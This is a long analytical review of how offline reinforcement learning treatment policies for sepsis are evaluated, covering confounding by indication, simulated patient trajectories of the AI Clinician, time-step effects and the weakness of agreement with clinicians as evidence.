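The figure of 0.006 follows from the effects that Rhee reports. Adjusting disability alone lowered the estimate by 0.0167, which Rhee reports as 218.6% of the total fall of 0.0076. Adjusting early worsening then raised it again. An adjustment that should cancel out moved the result well below zero, which suggests that the evaluation can be wrong by about 0.01 in either direction, an error at least as large as the original gain.

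A common check for hidden confounding had not raised any concern. The E-value is the strength of association that an unmeasured factor would need with both treatment and outcome to explain a result away. For a risk ratio RR above 1, it is

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

In the worked example, treated patients die 5.7 times as often as untreated ones, which gives an E-value of about 10.9. Severity explains all of the apparent harm despite this high E-value. Severe illness is 36 times as common among treated patients as among untreated ones, and it makes an untreated patient 12 times as likely to die.

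Rhee's largest three-month gain had an E-value of 18.4. E-values are calculated from risk ratios, but this gain is a difference between two policy values, so Rhee had to convert it. The conversion, which Rhee acknowledges is non-standard, depends on the estimate's statistical uncertainty. The E-value is therefore 18 or 302, depending on how many of the 15 evaluation runs count as independent, and it is hard to see what an E-value that varies this much could rule out.

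Several other checks also failed or pointed to a small effect:

- Importance sampling had an effective sample size of 94 patients, or 0.21% of the total.
- The agents' own Q values gave results 5 to 131 times as large as fitted Q-evaluation.
- A simpler method, with separate outcome models for patients who did and didn't receive a statin, found an apparent benefit that shrank by 75% after the subtraction. What remained was about 0.05 points on the seven-level disability scale.
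- Rhee tried to use differences between hospitals' prescribing rates as a natural experiment, but hospitals that prescribed more anticoagulants also differed in other ways.

Subtracting the prognosis can also remove real benefit, because the predicted outcomes already reflect usual treatment. In the worked example, the true average benefit is 4 points, and subtraction reduces it to 2.25. The loss is this large because severity almost determines who gets the drug. Rhee estimated a loss of at most 27% in the registry, and recovered 74% to 77% of the effects artificially added to simulated outcomes. Correcting for a 27% loss raises the three-month gain from 0.0033 to only about 0.0045.

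So the registry gives little reason to believe that the policy improves on doctors. Offline reinforcement learning may still help elsewhere, because these hospitals already followed the guidelines closely, which left little room for improvement, and 98% of the agent's inputs barely changed between its two decisions. Rhee turned the diagnostics into a six-step checklist and found that three widely cited studies, including the AI Clinician, had not reported the first step, fitted Q-evaluation. The checklist comes from this one registry and needs testing on others.

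### When adjustment is enough

Adjusting for the reasons patients were treated can change an estimate greatly when the records contain those reasons. *Fluid-limiting treatment strategies among sepsis patients in the ICU* estimated how limits on total fluid would affect mortality. Without adjustment, a 4-litre limit appeared to save many lives, as one would expect if healthier patients need less fluid. After adjustment, the lowest limits had the highest mortality. The researchers call this encouraging but not definitive. The reversal is evidence that the adjustment removed much of the bias, but it can't show how much is left.

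Measuring many variables does not guarantee that adjustment will remove confounding. In Rhee's registry, patients with atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) who received anticoagulants, which are meant to prevent strokes, had more recurrent strokes than those who did not, even after adjustment. Rhee attributes this to confounding, since the treated patients had had more severe strokes and only 527 untreated patients were available for comparison.

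Studies of early vasopressor use have the same difficulty. The review *Early Vasopressor Initiation Before Complete Fluid Resuscitation in Adults With Septic Shock* rated six of nine non-randomised studies as having a low risk of bias, yet two of those six reached opposite conclusions. The rating covers only the confounders that researchers could measure. The review therefore bases its main conclusion on two trials that assigned treatment at random.

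### Goals of care and negative controls

Withdrawal of treatment distorts what the model learns partly because the data lack patients' wishes, which hospitals could record. *Association of systolic, diastolic, mean, and pulse pressure with morbidity and mortality* excluded patients with do-not-resuscitate orders because these patients may have extremely low blood pressure for long periods without treatment. Including them in an agent's training data would make untreated hypotension look like normal practice.

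Excluding these patients leaves the agent with less to learn from about severe illness, because they are often among the sickest. If the order came late in the stay, excluding them also uses information that wasn't available earlier. An alternative is to add the order to the state from the time doctors write it, and to stop counting later treatment decisions as attempts to save the patient. The commentary *Improving sepsis care with Artificial Intelligence* goes further and suggests recording patients' stated preferences and advance directives. It objects to treating every death as a failure, which a reward based only on survival does.

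Negative controls can detect confounding that adjustment has missed. *A Selective Review of Negative Control Methods in Epidemiology* (2020) defines a negative control outcome as one that the treatment is known not to affect. If the analysis finds a link between the two anyway, some bias remains. *A systematic approach to improving the reliability and scale of evidence* (2018) used 52 such outcomes to test comparisons of depression treatments. One was ingrown nails, which no depression treatment is likely to cause.

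A negative control has to share the hidden causes that might distort the main result, so ingrown nails would be little use for sepsis. An earlier measurement, such as last week's creatinine, would work better, because a vasopressor given today can't have changed it. If patients in the same state differ in last week's creatinine according to whether they get the drug today, the state is missing something about their illness that influences treatment. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence, because doctors may also be reacting to something unrelated to the kidneys.

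### What the records cannot settle

Suppose the records of the 1,000 invented patients don't include severity. They show only that 73 of 200 treated patients died and 51 of 800 untreated ones. These numbers could come from a drug that saves severely ill patients, as in the worked example, or from one that kills nearly a third of the people who take it, if doctors gave it to patients at random. No algorithm can determine which happened from these records alone, however many patients they contain. Gottesman and colleagues point out that statistics can't verify that a dataset includes every confounder, so researchers have to rely on knowledge of the disease and of how doctors make decisions.

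Dead-ends raise the same problem. If doctors withdrew treatment from all 50 patients in a state and all 50 died, an agent would probably assign that state the lowest possible value, and the clinical markers would very likely also show that the patients were desperately ill. But the records would look the same whether the doctors were right that nobody could survive or continued treatment would have saved 20 of the 50.

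## What clinicians find when they inspect simulated patient courses

Hospital records can't show how a patient would have done on a different treatment, but some agents can generate a detailed guess. The AI Clinician plans with a model of how patients move between states, and that model can also simulate a hospital stay that a doctor can read like a chart. Ji and colleagues looked for errors in their rebuilt AI Clinician using their method, trajectory inspection. They picked cases where the agent did something surprising, simulated what its model predicted would happen, and compared the simulation with the patient's real course and medical notes.

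### Choosing the cases

Each simulation starts from a state that a real patient was in. The program draws a treatment from the policy, then draws the next state from the probabilities the model learned for that state and treatment. It repeats this until the patient reaches a final state, either survival or death at 90 days, or until 20 steps have passed. The outcome depends partly on chance, so Ji and colleagues ran five simulations from each starting point.

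In one search, Ji and colleagues looked for unusually aggressive treatment. In 15 states, doctors had chosen the agent's recommended treatment at most 1% of the time. They selected one of the ten states where doctors had chosen it least often, in which the agent recommended far more treatment than doctors usually gave.

In the other search, the researchers looked for outcomes that seemed too good. They simulated every test patient's stay from its first state, found the states where the simulated rewards most exceeded the real ones, and picked a patient who had started in one of them.

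This second search would turn up cases even if the model were perfect. If 10% of patients in some state die, the chance that a given patient dies while all five simulated copies survive is 0.1 × 0.9⁵, or about 6%. A large gap is therefore a good reason to read the notes, but it isn't evidence of an error.

### A patient recovering from heart surgery

The first case was a woman who had just had coronary bypass surgery. Doctors gave her fluid and a vasopressor about 8 hours into her intensive care stay, and by 20 hours they had stopped or greatly reduced both. Her lungs had shown signs of excess fluid, so the doctors later gave her diuretics to remove it. She went home in good condition five days after the operation.

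At 20 hours, she was in a state with mostly normal measurements. The most common treatment there was no vasopressor and 30 mL of fluid over four hours, probably just enough to keep the intravenous line open. The agent recommended 848 mL and a vasopressor at 0.13 μg/kg/min. Doctors had chosen the agent's treatment on 6 of the 632 visits to this state in the training data. Ji and colleagues think the agent's treatment would probably have put more fluid into her lungs.

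The simulations were odd too. In two of the five, she left intensive care within four hours of receiving the vasopressor, and in most of them she left while still on it. Her blood pressure also barely responded to the drug. In one simulation she received 0.675 μg/kg/min, a very large dose, and her pressure didn't rise until two steps later. This is partly because the simulated readings are the medians of whichever patient group she is in, so her pressure can change only when she changes group. But the agent plans with those same groups, so its estimate of the drug's effect is equally imprecise.

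She may not have had sepsis. The cohort rule requires antibiotics, laboratory tests for infection and a SOFA score of at least 2. Surgeons routinely give antibiotics to prevent infection, and a patient who is on a ventilator and a vasopressor after an operation easily scores 2. There is no mention of an infection in the published extract from her notes. Ji and colleagues suggest adding the surgical context to the agent's state, which would at least let it distinguish patients like her from patients in septic shock.

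### A man with lung cancer

The second patient had collapsed. Doctors ruled out a heart attack and found a large amount of fluid around his right lung and a mass that turned out to be stage IIIA lung cancer. He improved quickly once they drained the fluid, and they began reducing his vasopressor 44 hours into the record. But the tumour remained, and twelve days after the record ended, he, his family and his doctors agreed on comfort care. He died shortly afterwards.

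In all five simulations, the patient received fluid and vasopressors sparingly and was alive at 90 days. Two of the simulated stays ended after four hours and a third after twelve. Ji and colleagues say these outcomes aren't credible, because adjusting fluid and vasopressors would not have treated his cancer.

That's right, but the agent's inputs didn't include the cancer. The AI Clinician's published code even leaves out the Elixhauser index, a summary of chronic illnesses that the original paper lists as an input. The model therefore treated him as a typical member of a group with similar measurements. If 85% of that group survive, five simulated courses will all end in survival 44% of the time. The forecast could be accurate for the group and still badly wrong for him, and a doctor who saw only the same 47 variables might have made the same forecast.

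### Why the simulated stays end too early

The early endings led Ji and colleagues to a flaw in the data preparation. The code keeps at most 20 four-hour steps of each stay. If the patient is still in intensive care at that point, it adds a final move to "survived" or "died", depending on whether the patient was alive at 90 days. The model can't distinguish this added ending from a real discharge. It also can't learn that these endings all happen at step 20, because the state doesn't record how many steps have passed. It therefore spreads them over earlier steps, and a simulated stay can end at any step, even for a critically ill patient on full treatment.

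To check this, Ji and colleagues simulated patient stays under the doctors' own policy. The lengths of these stays should have matched the real ones, but real stays clustered around a typical length, while simulated stays were most often short and became steadily rarer as they got longer.

The simulations in which Komorowski and colleagues matched the average mortality also matched the average length, at 14.51 steps against 14.42 in the data. But a matching average can hide the problem completely. If every patient had the same 6.9% chance of finishing at each step, the average stay would be 14.5 steps, yet about a quarter of patients would finish within four steps (16 hours) and another quarter would stay beyond step 20.

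One fix is to leave out the artificial final move when estimating how patients move between states, but the model then learns nothing from the 90-day outcomes of the patients who stayed longest. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Survival Outcomes Under Censoring* (2026) deals with the related case in which the outcome is unknown because observation stopped. Treating the last observed time as the time of death makes survival look too short, so the paper's estimators give extra weight to patients whose records weren't cut off.

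### Treatments learned from six patients

The aggressive recommendation for the heart surgery patient has a simpler cause. All six patients who received that treatment in her state survived, compared with 148 of the 161 (92%) who received the common treatment, so the agent chose the treatment with the higher survival rate.

Six patients are far too few to show that the rare treatment has lower mortality than the common one. If both had 8% mortality, all six patients on the rare treatment would still survive 60% of the time. Even if its true mortality were 39%, all six would survive about 5% of the time. The agent also picks the treatment with the best apparent outcome from up to 25 options, which makes it more likely to choose one that did well by chance. With three equally rare treatments, all with 8% mortality, the chance that at least one has no deaths among its six patients is 94%.

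The AI Clinician's restriction to treatments that doctors gave reasonably often doesn't prevent this, because the code requires only five uses in a given state. Ji and colleagues looked at the 100 states where doctors had used the agent's recommendation least, which account for 26.2% of the training data. Doctors had given the recommended treatment an average of 6.4 times per state, compared with 154.5 times for the most common treatment. In 99 of these states doctors usually gave no vasopressor, but the agent recommended one in 87, and in 49 the dose was large (above the median dose doctors gave).

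### Leaving intensive care on a vasopressor

Doctors normally wean a patient off vasopressors and watch them for a while before discharge. Ji and colleagues counted how often patients who survived were on a vasopressor in the last step of their record:

| Patients who survived | On any vasopressor | On a large dose |
|---|---|---|
| Real stays that ended in discharge | 4.9% | 2.6% |
| Real stays cut off at step 20 | 10.3% | 5.6% |
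| Simulated stays that ended in discharge | 52.8% | 31.2% |

Even the 4.9% is probably too high. The data record the highest dose in each four-hour step, so a patient who came off vasopressors early in the last step still counts as being on them. The cut-off stays add more apparent discharges on vasopressors. The model learns from these examples that such discharges are possible, and Ji and colleagues conclude that the agent then treats them as a goal.

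The jump to 52.8% may only reflect that this agent gives vasopressors much more often than doctors do. If simulated stays can end at any moment regardless of treatment, the share that end on a vasopressor will equal the share of time patients spend on one. The share would then go up even if the agent had learned nothing about discharge. Repeating the count in simulations under the doctors' policy would separate the two explanations.

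### Would shorter time steps help?

Jeter and colleagues had argued that four-hour time steps hide the link between blood pressure and treatment. Sun and Tang (2025) ran the first controlled comparison of step sizes in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*. They trained agents on the same 18,377 MIMIC-III stays, divided into steps of 1, 2, 4 or 8 hours, and evaluated each policy on test data at all four step sizes. They conclude that steps of one or two hours gave the best and most stable results, provided the agent used a fixed estimate of the doctors' policy during training.

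The differences are small, though. On the four-hour test data, the estimated survival of these policies ranged from 94.4% to 94.9%, against 94.1% for the doctors, and each estimate was uncertain by about two percentage points either way. On the one-hour data, the four-hour policy had the highest estimate, 97.6%, but it rested on the equivalent of only 26 stays out of roughly 2,750. Shorter steps mean more decisions per stay, and so more chances for the policy and the doctors to disagree, which makes a fine-grained policy harder to evaluate even if it's better.

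*The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) reports a more worrying result for intensive care patients on insulin infusions. Careful researchers, including Sun and Tang, pair each treatment with measurements from the previous time step, so that an agent can't see a treatment's results before choosing it. But if a nurse measures high glucose at 2:00 and raises the insulin at 2:15, and both fall in the same step, the reading appears to come after the change it prompted. Dividing the data into steps reversed cause and effect in this way for more than 70% of the pairs of glucose readings and insulin adjustments. *Discretizing Logged Interaction Data Biases Learning for Decision-Making* (Schulam, 2018) had described this kind of bias as a form of confounding.

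Frost and colleagues then trained agents on data from 30 virtual patients with diabetes and tested them on the same simulator, where they could see the true outcomes. Every agent trained on four-hour steps did worse than the simulated clinician whose decisions it had learned from. Fitted Q-evaluation on the processed data didn't detect this and predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the agents achieved. The size of the effect may not carry over to sepsis, because the disease is different and the virtual clinician acted at random times instead of when a patient got worse. But Sun and Tang also evaluated their policies on data divided into steps, so the small differences they found don't show that four-hour steps are harmless.

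### A range instead of a single score

The six-patient problem also affects the ICU-Sepsis benchmark. The benchmark gives rare treatments the average effect of the common ones, and this rule covers 87% of all combinations of state and treatment. The software also offers a harsher rule, under which any rare treatment kills the patient.

Alif, Mustari and Afrin (2026), in *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support*, calculated how much this choice matters:

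| Policy | Stays with at least one rare treatment | Survival if rare treatments kill | Survival if they are average | Highest possible survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random treatment | 98.9% | 0.8% | 78.0% | 99.7% |
| Doctors | 47.6% | 41.6% | 78.2% | 89.2% |
| Best policy using only common treatments | 0% | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |

The harsh rule counts every stay that includes a rare treatment as a death, so it gives a lower bound on survival whatever those treatments really do. The upper bound assumes that all of these patients survive, so it equals the lower bound plus the share of stays that include a rare treatment. For doctors, that is 41.6% + 47.6% = 89.2%. The usual figure of 78.2% is an upper bound only if rare treatments are no better than common ones, which the data can't confirm.

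Alif and colleagues propose that researchers report this range, and say that one policy beats another only if the bottom of its range is above the top of the other's. By this standard, we can't conclude from the benchmark that its best policy beats the doctors, because the bottom of the policy's range is 87.5%, below the doctors' 89.2%. When at least one of the policies compared uses rare treatments, researchers can settle only 6.6% of comparisons without making an assumption about those treatments. If they assume the treatments have no hidden benefit, they can settle 46.3%.

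A range like this would have shown that the recommendation for the heart surgery patient was poorly supported, since it rests on 6 observations. It wouldn't have helped the man with cancer, because a range for rare treatments can't make up for a missing diagnosis. Alif and colleagues tested their method on simulated sepsis patients whose true responses they knew. When they gave it the exact effects of the common treatments, none of its 152,237 conclusions was wrong. When they estimated those effects from a limited number of simulated stays, about one in ten was wrong. When they left diabetes status out of the model, the error rate reached 43.7%.

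### From striking cases to counts

Komorowski and colleagues dismissed Jeter and colleagues' single patient as "proof-by-example", and the same objection applies to trajectory inspection. Ji and colleagues looked for the strangest cases, so, as they acknowledge, their two patients don't show how common such errors are. The real evidence in their study is the counts that followed. Reading one chart suggested that patients were leaving on vasopressors, and a program could then check every simulated stay for this.

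A program can't do this for the cancer case, because somebody has to read the notes to see that survival was implausible. Estimating how often such errors occur would take a random sample of patients. If reviewers found one in 6 of 60 randomly chosen stays, the true rate would probably lie between 4% and 20%. Ji and colleagues recommend fixing the faults and inspecting again, but they don't rebuild the agent, so we don't know whether the fixes would improve its policy.

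The method also needs an agent with a model that can simulate patients, and many agents learn only Q values. A researcher could train a separate simulator for such an agent, but then a strange course might come from an error in the simulator rather than in the agent.

*Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions* (2020) describes a way to choose cases for review without simulating anything. The method finds the recorded steps whose removal would most change a policy's estimated value, and a doctor reviews them. In data on 346 patients with low blood pressure, it flagged six steps. One of them, a sudden drop in blood pressure that nobody had treated, had a 29% influence on the estimate. The patient was alert, with normal urine output and normal pressure before and after, so the intensive care doctor judged that the reading was an error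 or a brief, unimportant dip. In another step, treatment seemed to come too late, and the doctor attributed this to a wrong timestamp. After the researchers corrected both records, neither step was still influential. Only the second correction makes me uneasy, because treatment does sometimes come late, and moving it to when a doctor would expect it could erase a real delay.

 The risk is greatest where a correction happens to make the doctors look better.

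Better simulators won't remove the need for these checks. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a patient world model for health system simulation in intensive care*, trained a much larger model on MIMIC-IV. It predicts death in hospital with an AUROC of 0.937, and its simulated patients stay in intensive care for an average of 2.92 days, compared with 2.80 for real patients. Yet in 40% of its simulated episodes of breathing support, the support continues until the patient leaves the unit or the 14-day simulation ends. The real figure is 11%. This resembles the AI Clinician's discharges on vasopressors, and again the problem can't be seen in the average length of stay.

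Inspection works best on courses that look wrong, but as simulators improve, a larger share of their errors will be in courses that look plausible. In *InterGenEHR$^+$* (2026), four clinicians rated simulated courses of patients on a form of external lung support and gave average scores of 3.7 to 4.2 out of 5 for qualities such as plausibility. The review *Medical world models* (2026) warns that a plausible course doesn't prove that the simulator is reliable, because a model can reproduce the usual patterns of care without learning what the treatments do. For example, a simulated patient whose blood pressure recovers on norepinephrine and who goes home a week later will look plausible to a doctor even if the model has the drug's effect on survival wrong.

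## Why agreement with clinicians is weak evidence

Many papers on treatment agents report how often the agent recommends what the doctor did. In some, doctors also judge whether a recommendation, or an explanation of it, looks sensible. Researchers call both agreement, but neither shows that patients would do better. An agent can match past treatment just by copying it, and a doctor's approval depends on what the doctor already expects.

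### Matching the recorded treatment

The basic metric is the share of time steps at which the agent and the doctor choose the same treatment. If doctors in some state choose treatment a with probability μ(a), and the policy chooses it with probability π(a), then

agreement = Σ π(a) μ(a).

Suppose doctors give a small amount of fluid 60% of the time, a large amount 30% of the time and none 10% of the time. A policy that always gives the small amount, the most common choice, agrees with them 60% of the time, and no policy can do better. A policy that always gives the large amount agrees only 30% of the time, even if the large amount would save the most lives, because the agreement calculation doesn't include survival.

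Researchers can raise agreement as far as the data allow by training an agent to reproduce the doctors' treatments, which is called behaviour cloning. In *From Black Box to Bedside*, Lan, Yu and Charles trained sepsis agents on MIMIC-III and raised agreement from 0.231 to 0.906 by adding a behaviour cloning term. They report that the policy's estimated value didn't fall, which is useful to know, but the higher agreement is the term's intended effect.

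The training loss used by Romero-Hernández and Camara (2026), in *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*, makes the trade-off explicit. For a single drug it is

loss = −λ × Q(s, π(s)) + (π(s) − a)²,

where π(s) is the policy's dose, a is the doctor's dose and λ is a weight. If Q rises by g for each extra unit of the drug, the loss is lowest when

π(s) = (doctors' average dose in that state) + λg/2.

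The policy gives the usual dose plus an adjustment. The researchers choose λ, so they largely choose how closely the policy agrees with doctors.

*From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (Wanjari, 2026) reports several versions of the metric for two agents, the second of which has an extra penalty for treatments unlike those in the records.

| Metric | Standard agent | Agent with penalty |
|---|---|---|
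| Same treatment as the doctor | 68.7% | 64.2% |
| Probability the policy gives to the doctor's treatment | 0.574 | 0.568 |
| Average difference in vasopressor dose level | 0.496 | 0.572 |
| Same treatment in the last few steps of a stay | 75.0% | 86.4% |
| Q value of the policy's treatment minus that of the doctor's | −0.017 | +0.014 |

The standard agent does better on the first three metrics, but Wanjari says it collapsed into behaviour cloning. The paper's headline result is the fourth metric, on which the agent with the penalty does better. Wanjari therefore treats less agreement over the whole stay as an improvement, but more agreement at the end as a sign of safety. The reason given is that a survivor's last treatments probably stabilised them, while a dying patient's last treatments were a response to a crisis. But doctors often withdraw treatment in a dying patient's last hours,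 and Ren and Liao found that an agent can learn to copy this. The last row isn't an independent check either, because it uses the agent's own Q values.

The near-copy in Wanjari's study reached 69% agreement and Lan and colleagues' agent reached 91%, both on records from the same hospital. The two studies probably prepared the states or treatments differently, so comparing agreement figures across papers can be misleading.

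High agreement can also come from one treatment being very common. In Jia and colleagues' test data, patients were on a vasopressor 15% of the time, so a policy that never recommended one would be right about whether to give the drug 85% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

For the policy that never gives a vasopressor, observed agreement and chance agreement are both 85%, so κ is 0. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) report in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* that their system matched doctors on 90.5% of vasopressor decisions and 67.6% of fluid decisions. The vasopressor figure may be higher only because doctors vary less in their use of vasopressors.

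Liu and colleagues found that their agent's fluid policy was more similar to the doctors' policy than to random treatment, but most similar to giving no fluid at all. Doctors give little or no fluid at many time steps, so a policy that undertreats can look fairly similar to theirs.

*Evaluating the Predictability of Sepsis Disease Progression with Dynamics Models* (Park, Sivaraman and Perer, 2024) suggests that clinicians' recorded treatments vary too little for an agent to learn from. In its preliminary results, adding the treatment to a model didn't significantly improve predictions of how a patient's severity would change. If that holds more widely, a policy can easily agree with clinicians in data that contain little evidence about which treatment is better.

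### Linking agreement to survival

Some studies also measure whether patients did better when their doctors happened to treat them as the agent would have. Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026) describes a recent example involving an agent that recommends ventilator settings. Patients whose care was closer to its recommendations had 5.0 more days free of the ventilator in a group of 283 patients, and 3.1 more in a group of 1,011. But nobody had assigned those patients to treatment guided by the agent, so their care may have been closer to its recommendations because they were healthier.

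Romero-Hernández and Camara's sedation study is a good place to see how this happens. They used 47,144 intensive care stays and trained two policies that set hourly doses of opioids, propofol and two other types of sedative. Policy A's reward depended only on reducing pain, while policy B's also penalised death up to 30 days after discharge. For each stay they calculated

agreement = 1 − average of (|doctor's dose − policy's dose| / largest recorded dose),

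averaging over all hours and drugs. Agreement with policy A had a rank correlation of +0.119 with mortality, and agreement with policy B had one of −0.316. They suggest that including survival in the reward could be critical for learning safer policies.

A policy that never gives any drug has an agreement of 1 minus the patient's average relative dose, so the correlation between its agreement and mortality is the correlation between dose and mortality with the sign reversed. A policy that always gives the largest dose has the opposite correlation. If sicker patients receive more of the drugs, the first policy looks safe and the second looks dangerous; if they receive less, the reverse is true. Neither policy uses any information about the patient, so agreement can correlate with mortality in either direction even when a policy has learned nothing about treatment.

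Romero-Hernández and Camara's own analysis fits this explanation. Policy A's doses resembled those that doctors gave to patients with many chronic illnesses, whereas policy B's doses moved further from the doctors' doses as the number of illnesses rose. They regard B's lower opioid doses as suitable caution with fragile patients, and they may be right, but B would also show a negative correlation if it gave everyone the doses that healthier patients tend to get. Propofol contributed most to B's result, and doctors often avoid it in unstable patients because it lowers blood pressure.

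B's reward makes the correlation even less surprising. Training pushed B towards treatments associated with survival in these records, so B should match the doctors of survivors more often, whether those treatments saved the patients or were just given to patients who were less ill. Romero-Hernández and Camara list confounding by indication among the study's limitations and call the findings preliminary.

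A regression can adjust for some of these differences. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* uses the model

outcome = β₀ + β₁ × (average distance between policy and doctor) + adjustments,

where the adjustments cover age, chronic illness, ventilation, lactate, shock index and SOFA at baseline. Distance combines the differences in fluid level and vasopressor level. For the study's main policy, β₁ for death in hospital was 0.48. This is a logistic regression with distance in standard deviations, so one standard deviation more disagreement goes with e^0.48, or about 1.6, times the odds of death. Policies trained on survival alone, or on SOFA and lactate as well, gave about the same figure.

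Adjusting for the patient's condition at baseline doesn't account for changes later in the records, which cover up to 72 hours. A patient who collapses on the second day receives more treatment, so their care differs more from any policy that favours low doses, and they are also more likely to die.

The researchers included a policy that picks treatments at random and found only weak, inconsistent associations. They take this as a sign that variation in treatment alone doesn't explain their results. But a random policy can't detect the problem. With five dose levels from 0 to 4, these are its average distances from what the doctor gave:

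| Doctor's dose level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Policy that always gives level 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The random policy is equally far from an untreated patient and from one on the highest dose, so distance from it doesn't rise steadily with severity. A policy that never treats would be a much better control, because distance from it is the amount of treatment given. If disagreement with that policy also predicted death after the same adjustments, then an association between death and disagreement with an agent would be no evidence in the agent's favour.

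The table also explains why disagreement with the main policy went with higher doses of fluid and vasopressor. The researchers read this as a sign that the policy gets good outcomes with less treatment, but patients who receive more treatment are necessarily further from any policy that favours low doses. The results also held, though more weakly, among 4,404 patients in Amsterdam, but doctors there presumably also give more treatment to sicker patients.

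*medR* measures a policy's quality by its agreement with clinicians on patients who survived, on the view that their treatment is worth matching. But *medR* also warns that robust patients can survive poor treatment, and that warning applies to this metric too. *Position* (2024) reports more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on public sepsis data. Random baselines beat reinforcement learning agents in some of them, depending on the reward and the evaluation method. A study that reports a single agreement metric without simple baselines is therefore hard to interpret.

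### What doctors do with the advice

Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, 2023) watched 24 intensive care clinicians think aloud as they worked through real sepsis cases with recommendations from the AI Clinician. Some ignored the advice throughout, and some relied on part of it in every decision. Others accepted or rejected each recommendation as a whole. A fourth group "negotiated" by following one part of a recommendation and changing, rejecting or delaying another. A simple count of agreements would miss this last kind of response. Explanations made the clinicians more confident in the AI and in their own decisions, but didn't appear to change how often they followed its recommendations.

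The 2026 experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues also measured whether the decisions were any good. Their system looks up the 100 most similar time steps from past patients and recommends the treatment with the lowest mortality among them. The researchers chose six complicated cases, each with 14 to 16 possible treatments. Five experienced critical care doctors, who didn't see the system's output, rated every treatment from 1 (most likely to harm) to 7 (most likely to help). A choice counted as optimal if it had the top rating for that case. The 228 physicians in the experiment each received one of three kinds of advice, and each also decided one case without any:

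| Advice | Optimal choices | Expected if physicians always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

No kind of advice led to significantly better or worse decisions than no advice, although a single recommendation led to significantly better decisions than a list of options to avoid. Physicians who saw a single poor recommendation often chose a treatment next to it on the grid of fluid and vasopressor levels. The researchers suggest that the advice prompted these physicians to think again. This could be true, but with only six cases, the result may depend on which treatments happened to be next to the poor recommendations.

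Physicians chose the recommended treatment 26.8% of the time when they saw the recommendation and 8.0% of the time when they didn't. The increase did not differ significantly between good and poor advice. So if researchers show physicians an agent's output before asking what they would do, much of the agreement may come from seeing that output.

In the usual tests, this system had a higher estimated value than the doctors on 6,928 past patients and matched most of their decisions. But in patients with abnormal readings in many organ systems, its estimated advantage fell significantly and became a small, uncertain disadvantage. Overall agreement mostly reflects routine cases, where doctors need the least help.

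The physicians also disagreed with each other. Without advice, they chose an average of 7.7 different treatments per case. If they had spread their choices evenly over 7.7 options, two physicians would have picked the same one only 13% of the time. An uneven spread would give a higher figure, but agreement between doctors on cases like these is limited. The panel gave its top rating to as many as four treatments for one case. A reported match with "the clinician" in a hard case may therefore depend on which clinician was on duty.

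Doctors agree much more about how a patient's stay went overall. In the clinical narratives study, three clinicians read 150 discharge summaries and scored each patient's course from 1 to 5. Their agreement was 0.917 on a version of kappa that penalises large differences more. The scale makes agreement easier because scores of 1 and 2 are for patients who died and 3 to 5 are for survivors, so knowing whether the patient survived narrows the score to two or three values. Recognising a good outcome afterwards is also a different skill from knowing which treatment will produce it.

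### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is plausible if a doctor finds it convincing, and faithful if it correctly describes what determined the model's output. Suppose an agent recommends norepinephrine and the explanation cites a MAP of 58 and a rising lactate. A doctor would probably approve. But the agent might be repeating the previous dose, and would have recommended the same thing at a MAP of 80. The doctor can judge from experience whether the stated reasons would justify the treatment, but not whether they were the agent's reasons. Checking that requires testing the model, for example by changing the MAP and seeing whether the recommendation changes.

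Lan and colleagues converted their agents' policies into small decision trees that a doctor can read. The trees gave the same recommendation as the original policy at least 99.8% of the time. But a tree can match a policy on recorded patients and still differ from it on unusual ones. If a tree reproduces a policy that agrees with doctors 91% of the time, it also mostly describes what those doctors usually do.

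Even when an explanation reveals a fault, clinicians may not act on it. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this with 457 hospital clinicians in the United States in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. The clinicians read cases of acute respiratory failure and judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some of the AI predictions came from deliberately biased models, such as one that relied on the patient's age. Half the clinicians, chosen at random, also received explanations in the form of images highlighting the parts of the chest X-ray the model had used.

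Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. A normal model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with explanations. A biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with explanations, but that difference of about 2 points could easily be chance. The clinicians should have noticed from the highlighted areas that something was wrong, but mostly they didn't. This was a study of diagnosis, which has a right answer to check against. Sepsis treatment often doesn't, so I see little reason to expect clinicians to catch more faults there.

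### When clinical expectation is wrong

Doctors' expectations also change, sometimes completely. In 2001, a trial in a Belgian surgical intensive care unit found that using insulin to keep blood sugar between 80 and 110 mg/dL lowered deaths in the unit from 8.0% to 4.6%, and many hospitals adopted the practice. In 2009, the much larger NICE-SUGAR trial, with 6,104 patients, found that this tight control increased deaths. Within 90 days, 27.5% of patients under tight control had died, compared with 24.9% of those with a target of 180 or less. Many reviewers in 2005 would therefore have faulted an agent for leaving blood sugar at 150, though most would have accepted that decision by 2010.

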